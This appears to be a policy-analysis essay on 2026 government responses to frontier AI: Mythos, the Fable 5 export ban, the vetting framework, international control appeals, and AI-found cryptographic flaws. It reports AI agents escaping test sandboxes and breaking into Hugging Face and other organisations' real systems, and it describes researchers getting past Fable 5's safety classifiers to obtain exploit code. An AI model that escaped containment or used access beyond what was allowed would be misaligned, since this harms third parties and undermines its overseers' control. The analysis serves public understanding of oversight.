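OpenAI had also held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, and governments hardly noticed. In April 2026, US officials reacted to Anthropic's Mythos on the day it was announced. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of banks at five, all important to the whole financial system. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, confirmed the meeting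 on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

The speed is less remarkable given that many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting, and that Anthropic had been discussing the model with American officials before announcing it. A restricted release can give governments time to prepare, which they did not have with ChatGPT.

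The IMF's spring meetings opened the following week. On 12 April its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that the global monetary system was not ready for the risks, according to The News' *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026). Bloomberg's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026) reports that fears about Anthropic's models dominated conversations at the meetings. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that month that the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", Computer Weekly reports. In June Georgieva said such models could be used to destroy the financial system.

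IMF staff take a calmer view in their own analysis, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). They argue that AI speeds up the discovery and possible exploitation of flaws more than it creates new kinds of attack. Banks share software, cloud companies and payment systems, so one flaw can affect many of them at once, and attackers may move faster than people can respond. AI also helps banks defend themselves.

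Financial supervisors could immediately tell banks to check their systems because they already had a mandate, as Italy's data protection authority did in 2023. The danger from Mythos also fell on an identifiable group, which brings it closer to Birkland's definition of a focusing event than ChatGPT was. ChatGPT and R1 became political priorities after millions of people had tried them, but hardly any of the officials who worried about Mythos could have used it. They relied on Anthropic's account and on a list of real flaws that other companies could check.

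### What did the June executive order ask for?

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. Much of it concerns cyber defence. The order gave agencies 30 days to strengthen federal networks, and gave the Treasury the same time to form a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

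Section 3, on new models, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking ability and a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate it a "covered frontier model". Earlier American and European rules had used the amount of training computation as a rough proxy for danger. The new threshold depends on what a model can do, but companies cannot see the standard in advance.

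The second task was to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model counted as covered, and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer would choose those partners together. Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, although press accounts often describe them as 30 days before public release. Partners may have the model for some time before the public does, so the total delay could be longer.

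Trump also specified that the section does not authorize any mandatory licence or clearance before release. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the Congressional Research Service notes that developers may decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the problems. The order also provided no new money.

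### The letter of 12 June

A week after the order, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that could help with hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got past them would usually obtain only something of little use in an attack.

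At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, wherever that person was, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

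Lutnick had used an "is-informed letter", a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains, but applying one to a chatbot was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

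Mayer Brown thinks both legal grounds are hard to apply to this case. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and users of Fable 5 never received the weights. Meanwhile, Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement covered every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the directive.

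The law firm does accept that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But it is doubtful whether that worry justified a worldwide restriction under these particular rules.

### Four explanations for the restriction

The best-documented trigger is a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

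Anthropic did not dispute the finding but considered it trivial. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several older models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It also reported that every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. More than 80 security executives and experts sided with the company in an open letter two days after the ban.

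Lutnick gave a broader reason, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. A person close to Anthropic said in the same report that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

Two other explanations concern Anthropic's relationship with the government. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Others saw the ban as a continuation of an older dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk.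 An unnamed White House official, however, told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had imposed the controls only when that failed.

The government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then the name of the American testing institute, for that evaluation. Yet Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought that even a small gap in the safeguards was too much for a model this capable, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

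The Amazon report explains the timing best, since the fear of foreign spies applied equally on 9 June, when the government allowed the launch. It does not fully explain how severe the response was. If older models could do the same things, taking Fable 5 offline removed little danger, and a less hostile relationship might have led to a quiet fix over the weekend.

### How the restriction ended

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would then return, as InfoQ (2026) reports. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations named in an annex to his new letter to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

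So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if officials cared more about who was using a model than about how well it refused requests. A government list of approved users also resembles the multi-tiered access paper's proposal that regulators administer access tiers themselves, but the government has not published criteria for joining the list.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the ban. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more ordinary programming requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the other terms in Lutnick's letter: the company would look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls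 if it did not. The agreement to cooperate on protocols went well beyond repairing one flaw, because it gave the government a continuing say in future releases.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, but only for a small group whose names it had shared with the government. The company had planned an open launch but restricted it at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the process was not quite optimal. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, adds that officials approved users one by one. Twelve days later the government agreed to a broad launch.

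No law required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. When Kessler was later asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The framework required by the June order was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to discuss it. Officials gave the details only to attendees. According to one report, even some attendees were unsure whether the text was finished, and no single official was in charge.

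One provision did become public. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open-weight models are exempt, at least for now. This is backwards as a safety measure, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. But it fits the government's policy, adopted after DeepSeek-R1, of promoting American open models against Chinese ones.

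The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unreleased on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked which models it covers and who may read it, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* on the legal site Lawfare.

### Did Mythos reverse American policy?

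Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in 2025 and later told agencies to remove obstacles to AI. Eighteen months into his term, his government was reviewing new models and holding some of them back. The four checks used for earlier cases point fairly consistently to Mythos as the main reason for the change.

The timing of Trump's June order is consistent with Mythos having influenced it. Anthropic says it worked with the government on the order's approach during "the past ten weeks" before 30 June, so the work began in the second half of April. The order's content is stronger evidence, since both the threshold for covered models and the new clearinghouse concern hacking, the skill that made Mythos unusual, whereas Biden's order also covered biological weapons and other dangers. The stated reasons are weaker evidence because the text doesn't mention any model by name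 and refers only to "new national security considerations".

Parts of the scheme predated Mythos. The Congressional Research Service notes that several tasks resemble those in Biden's order, and Anthropic had let government testers examine its models for nearly two years. Trump's dislike of regulation explains why the scheme was voluntary. Other companies' models were also getting better at finding software flaws, so another release would probably have forced the government to act within a year or so. Mythos most likely explains when the government changed course and why it concentrated on cyberattacks.

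The export directive would not have happened without the release of Fable 5 and the Amazon report, but the same report about a company on better terms with the White House might not have led to a ban. OpenAI faced a request and a twelve-day wait instead of a ban. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI agreed to the limits before its launch, while Anthropic's model was already in public use.

### Who gets access?

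Before 2026, governments outside the United States could usually assume that they would get a new American model at about the same time as everyone else, but Mythos ended that assumption. The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* reports that euro-area finance ministers demanded access after learning that no EU institution could see what the model was finding. The European Central Bank ran cybersecurity exercises, and Japan, Australia and Britain asked for briefings. These authorities supervise banks that run the same operating systems and browsers as American banks, so flaws known only to the Glasswing partners also affected the banks they supervise.

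Banks were in a similar position. JPMorganChase was a launch partner, and its competitors had good reason to want the same tool. Even the Federal Reserve, whose chair had helped warn the banks in April, had no access for months. Without access, a supervisor can tell a bank to prepare for a danger but cannot measure it independently.

The G7 leaders met in Evian while Fable 5 was offline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Lutnick were due to attend, and Trump sat with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at a session on 17 June. The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models. Trump's order uses that phrase for organisations, such as infrastructure operators, that the developer and the government choose together, but in Evian it meant countries. Being an ally evidently did not guarantee access, since the ban five days earlier had made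 no exception for allies.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, warned against depending on a few models. This was a practical concern because Canadian companies buy most of their advanced AI from the United States. Sobhan reports that some European legislators called Washington's power over access a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European models.

Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations and a former US trade representative, compares American control of frontier models to China's control of magnets. Other countries can build on American models and risk losing them overnight, or use domestic and open models, mostly Chinese, that are a step behind. He thinks many may accept the weaker models. That would undermine Washington's aim of getting allies to use American technology and strengthen the case China was already making to developing countries with free model weights.

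The American position has some merit. A model that can break into most of the world's computers is closer to a weapon than to ordinary software, and states do not share weapons equally. The director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on the day the controls ended. But unlike nuclear weapons, these models can also help fix the systems they could be used to attack. An ally that cannot use Mythos is less able to find flaws in its own systems. That also matters to American companies, because they depend on foreign banks, hospitals and telephone networks that use the same software.

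Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards alongside American officials before the launch. Conner asks whether companies that join the unpublished framework may still share a model with foreign governments. If they may not, the international testing that began at Bletchley would depend on American permission.

### Is this licensing without a law?

Froman regards June 2026 as a "historical tipping point" after which governments, instead of companies, will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The events of that month also showed how little law there was to govern that decision. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so officials who wanted to stop a model had to stretch rules written for other purposes.

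Several critics think a licensing system now exists in practice. Conner makes this case at length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the letter, the GPT-5.6 delay and the secret framework together have the effect of a licence, although no single step created one. Secrecy worries him most, because a president could let one political party use a new model before an election and keep it from the other, or approve a friendly company's model faster than a critic's, without anyone knowing.

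*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also argues that the June order was always going to work as involuntary preapproval, whatever its text promised. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that the export controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight.

"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to Anthropic, since Lutnick demanded a licence in his letter. It describes the wider system less well, because developers of open-weight models face no review and a company that ignores the framework breaks no law. The system is closer to a warning to a handful of companies, and its force depends on whether they believe the government would use export controls again and whether a court would let it.

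The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* focuses on procedure. It proposes that the Commerce Department publish the criteria for restricting a model, including how serious a flaw must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. The government's testing centre would examine models, and the export bureau would restrict one only on the centre's written finding. Before taking a widely used model offline, officials would have to make a written finding of broad and continuing harm. They would also have to tell the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The article concedes that the government might still have restricted Fable 5 under these rules.

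Defenders of the government's approach point out that Mythos found flaws that decades of human review had missed, and that Anthropic itself said the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. They argue that legislation is too slow when a jailbreak can appear online within hours, and that an official who believes a public model can help foreign spies break into power stations cannot wait for a committee hearing. Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

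The need for speed is a good argument for having an emergency power, and most of the critics accept it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by law, and Conner concedes that the action against the company may have been legitimate. Speed is a much weaker argument for secrecy afterwards. Officials could have explained the decision once Anthropic had fixed the flaw, and they could have published at least the outline of the August framework without revealing the classified tests.

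It also matters whether restricting one company's model reduces the danger. A few weeks' delay is useful if defenders repair their software in the meantime and no rival model offers attackers the same help. According to Anthropic's evidence, at least one rival model did offer the same help with the flaws in the Amazon report. Probably no rival matched the full abilities of Mythos in April, which is why the original decision to withhold that model has drawn less criticism than the ban in June.

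### The bills in Congress

Legislators objected within days. In an 18 June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they told Lutnick that he appeared to have found a significant new use for export controls, with consequences for the whole industry. Just before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it was applying. Some Republicans also had doubts. At the July hearing, Keith Self of Texas asked whether Congress should examine the export bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

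By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier models, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although OpenAI had wanted federal law to replace them.

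The proposals in Congress differ in how much they would require of developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which had support from both parties, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, a requirement that Trump's order says it does not authorise. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

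Any of the three would give officials a clearer legal basis than the one Lutnick used. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

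## Do incidents now move governments more than releases do?

The SAFE AI Act proposed making developers liable for their models' unintended actions, and several such cases had occurred shortly before it was drafted. Companies have less control over these incidents than over releases, for which they pick the date, write the announcement and can brief officials beforehand. In an incident, a model does something its developer did not intend, sometimes while the company is still testing it. Companies still influence the politics of incidents, because they usually hold the records and decide when to publish them.

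In 2026 a series of incidents brought the subject of losing control over AI to heads of government and the UN Security Council. By December the incidents had led to several declarations but, unlike some of that year's releases, hardly any binding measures.

### From a test at OpenAI to a break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known case began in July, when OpenAI was internally testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating a computer. The agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts a very large public library of AI models. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

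OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had played a part in a May incident at RubyGems, a public collection of code for the programming language Ruby. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. According to Parekh's newsletter article *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (2026), by late September the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. Probably few of these were as serious as the Hugging Face breach.

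Under Birkland's definition, the breach comes closer to being a focusing event than ChatGPT's launch did. It did actual harm, the victim could describe that harm in detail, and investigators had a failure to examine. It fits less well in that such incidents seem less rare with each new report, and voters had no direct experience of the breach, whereas they could see and try ChatGPT for themselves.

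### What AI company employees asked for in July

On 28 July, staff at the leading American developers published "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) connects the appeal to the hacking scandal earlier that month.

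The signatories described as "employees" included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In 2026 they asked for the means to slow down later, and did not say that the time had come. Their request was milder than the headlines about a slowdown suggested, and milder than the 2023 pause letter, which demanded an immediate halt.

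They reasoned that a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. A government could hold all of them to the same pace, but Washington could do this only for American companies. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) points out that China had spent the year closing the gap, building its own governance body and backing open models.

Parekh writes that President Trump called AI safety risks a "hoax" and used the same word about Amodei's push for a slower pace when he phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference.

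### The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models"

The next initiative came from two small countries with no frontier developer. In mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was contacting other leaders about AI. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he told the news agency NTB governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. The week before, Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team lead at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development.

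Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, then drafted a joint appeal. Stubb's office published it on 21 September, and the Dutch government did so the next day. In his office's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb said that people could compete over AI, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice.

The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), begins with the technology's potential and risks, then turns to the incidents. The leaders wrote that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They also cited warnings from scientists and executives before making three requests.

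They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get scientific expertise and evaluations they trust. They asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

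The leaders oddly addressed their request for mandatory testing to companies, which cannot make anything mandatory for their competitors, and did not promise to legislate themselves. A duty to test models before deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test, although a duty to let outsiders inspect the test environment might have helped. Shared incident reports fit the events of the summer much better than mandatory testing does.

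The official list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland appears twice, with its president and its prime minister.

| Region | Signatories on the official list of 21 September |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Moldova, the European Commission |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan |
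| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Singapore, Australia, Canada |

Press counts vary, partly because the call stayed open to other leaders. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later and named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the main absentees. France is also missing from the official list.

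The signatories thus wanted control over companies that answer to other governments. Their numbers have some political value, and they include significant powers such as Germany, Canada and the Commission. But among them, only the Commission had legal authority over what American developers offer across a large market.

### What the Security Council heard on 23 September

France held the Council's presidency in September and convened a high-level session on AI and international security during the General Assembly's busiest week. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but Stanciuc, citing the research organisation Security Council Report, writes that no earlier meeting had focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

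Four outsiders briefed the ambassadors: Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the same meeting, and Stanciuc.

| Speaker | Main requests or position |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and shared reporting; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design; licensing of frontier AI |
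| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways to verify commitments; global testing standards; notice of incidents that affect global security |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did; more use of open-source tools |
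| Fu Cong, China | More international cooperation, with equal weight for development and security |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, France | Joint rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism |
| Michael Kratsios, United States | Rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause |
| Alexander Repkin, Russia | National control over AI; talks between governments, by consensus |

The G7's voluntary code of 2023 encouraged developers to share information about incidents, but this was one item on a long list. Three years later, better incident reporting was the request on which all four invited speakers agreed. They were a leading critic of the companies, two frontier developers and the victim of a breach.

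The speakers disagreed about who was responsible. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Altman telling the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and Amodei warning that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Bengio, who had spoken first, put the responsibility on the companies. He told the ambassadors that "the race is not a law of nature" and that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to do so.

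Bengio is right that each company can slow itself down. OpenAI paused training twice between July and late September, according to Parekh. But a short pause after an accident does a company far less harm than falling a year behind a competitor, so the companies still have a case for common rules. That does not excuse them from taking the precautions they can take alone. Bengio also acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are marketing, and answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

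Delangue wanted more openness, whereas victims of an oil spill tend to demand restrictions on the industry. He warned against science-fiction imagery and fear-based stories, and thought the greatest danger was an imbalance of powerful AI between attackers and defenders, or between a few countries and everyone else. These views made it harder for advocates of strict limits to cite his company's experience in support of their case.

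*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that the American delegation rejected international controls, while China called for shared governance. China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026). But Fu's statement committed China to very little, and China had not signed the joint call two days earlier.

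The United States opposed global AI governance before the Hugging Face breach. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a summit in Washington on 25 June that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity, and that the Trump administration rejected plans for a global governance framework. Kratsios had taken the same position in New Delhi in February. In the week of the Council meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology. The incidents did not visibly change this policy on global bodies, though the United States agreed that month to a channel with Beijing for reporting incidents.

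### Britain's G20 plan and what had followed by December

Britain did not sign the joint call, probably because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had his own plan. He told the General Assembly on 22 September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and that he wanted the group to agree on common principles and standards to secure "transparency and access". B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) connects the speech to worries about AI safety that had grown in the weeks before it, and Burnham said that everyone had heard the warnings. He also said that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions, according to Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026).

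The G20 has 19 member countries plus the EU and the African Union. Its biggest advantage is that it includes all six of the main countries missing from the joint call. But it works by consensus, so the United States can block anything it opposes.

President Emmanuel Macron moved faster, hosting a meeting in Paris on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared limits on acceptable risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

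Only six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had also signed the September call, so Macron had added companies to the coalition but no government other than his own. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions but did not sign. Three days later Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

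On 30 November, the day Downing Street published the AI Security Institute's letter to him, Burnham named his G20 plan the Manchester Compact. Countries would agree that people must be able to intervene in what advanced AI does, that developers must report incidents, and that independent experts must check safety, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated domestic AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight at home.

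On 4 December the Greek news site Enikos, relaying a Politico report, listed familiar obstacles to the project: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements inside the British government and a very tight timetable. In its headline, Enikos called the project a "coalition of the willing", which may be what remains if the G20 cannot agree. No one has yet founded the international institution that the September signatories wanted states to explore.

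### Are incidents the stronger trigger?

Supporters of this view can point to a change in what leaders discuss. After DeepSeek-R1 and the Paris summit of 2025, many leaders talked mainly about investment. In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries signed a text about control, including Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa, which are seldom prominent in debates over frontier models. The text also covers incident reporting and access for outside evaluators, which are sensible responses to agents that break out of a company's own tests, and the leaders cited such break-outs as a reason for acting.

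A comparison of speed and legal force points the other way.

| Trigger | A prominent early response | Time taken | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Italy's data protection order | 4 months | Yes |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Britain announces a safety summit | 12 weeks | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Italy's data protection order | 10 days | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US officials call in bank chiefs | Same day | No |
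| Fable 5, June 2026 | US export licence requirement | 3 days | Yes |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Joint call by 20 countries and the Commission | About 2 months | No |

These are selected cases, and Italy's orders concerned personal data more than dangerous capabilities. Still, officials found a legal tool within days or months of several releases. After the breach, American legislators could not advance even a narrow bill. According to Parekh's summary of a *New York Times* report based on more than 20 interviews, Representative Ted Lieu proposed a law on "kill switches" but found too little interest. The chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote on AI legislation until 2027, according to the same summary.

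Part of the reason is that laws usually regulate products. A released model has customers, an owner and a launch date, and a regulator can order the owner to withdraw it. Often no rule clearly covers an experiment that goes wrong inside a company. Parekh notes that the EU AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a release in Europe, which left the legal status of the Hugging Face breach unclear. Existing hacking laws cover break-ins, but legislators wrote them with human intruders in mind.

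The incidents are also hard to separate from the releases just before them. Officials had spent the spring hearing about what Mythos could do to the world's software. OpenAI got permission for the broad launch of GPT-5.6 in early July, and the Hugging Face breach became public the same month. An agent needs the skills that made Mythos alarming to break into a company, so ministers probably saw the breach as confirming a warning that had come with a release. Without Mythos, the breach might have interested only security specialists.

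The timing suggests that insiders' warnings also helped prompt the joint call. Støre was contacting colleagues about two months after the breach but only a week after Hubinger's warning, and his remark about arms companies referred to what executives had said. The UN's annual gathering of leaders then determined when the call was published. The warnings were persuasive partly because of the incidents, but the breach alone did not produce a joint call in August.

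The Security Council would very likely have discussed AI in 2026 even without the incidents. A session on loss of control with three company heads present seems much less likely without them, as does a call from 20 countries for shared incident reports. The incidents have therefore probably changed what leaders discuss in public more than any recent release has, although releases have still led to more binding action.

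### Discoveries by models that nobody has released

In December 2026 the trigger governments faced was a research finding, rather than a release or an accident. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public.

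The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

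American officials acted before the announcement. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Washington also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. Unlike with ChatGPT, a few officials knew first, and everyone else had to rely on their word.

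A government outside that circle can still move to the post-quantum standards, which are public. This is the right remedy whichever older algorithm turns out to be weak. But replacing cryptography across a country's banks, ministries and hospitals takes years, and officials who do not know which algorithms are affected cannot decide what to replace first or check the claim that there is no immediate threat.

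Foreign governments also have a reason to be suspicious. The NSA protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that others do not know about. Foreign governments can worry that the agency might be exploiting this one without believing that it is. Anyone who has stored intercepted messages could decrypt them later if the method works on the algorithm that protected them.

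There are good reasons to tell few people about an unrepaired flaw. A secret shared with 193 governments would quickly reach criminals and hostile intelligence services, and publishing it before a repair would help attackers most. Security researchers commonly warn a software maker privately and publish after it has fixed the flaw. That practice is harder to follow with cryptographic algorithms, because thousands of organisations use them and no single company can repair every system, so somebody has to choose who hears first. In this case, two companies chose to tell the United States, which then chose to tell Britain.

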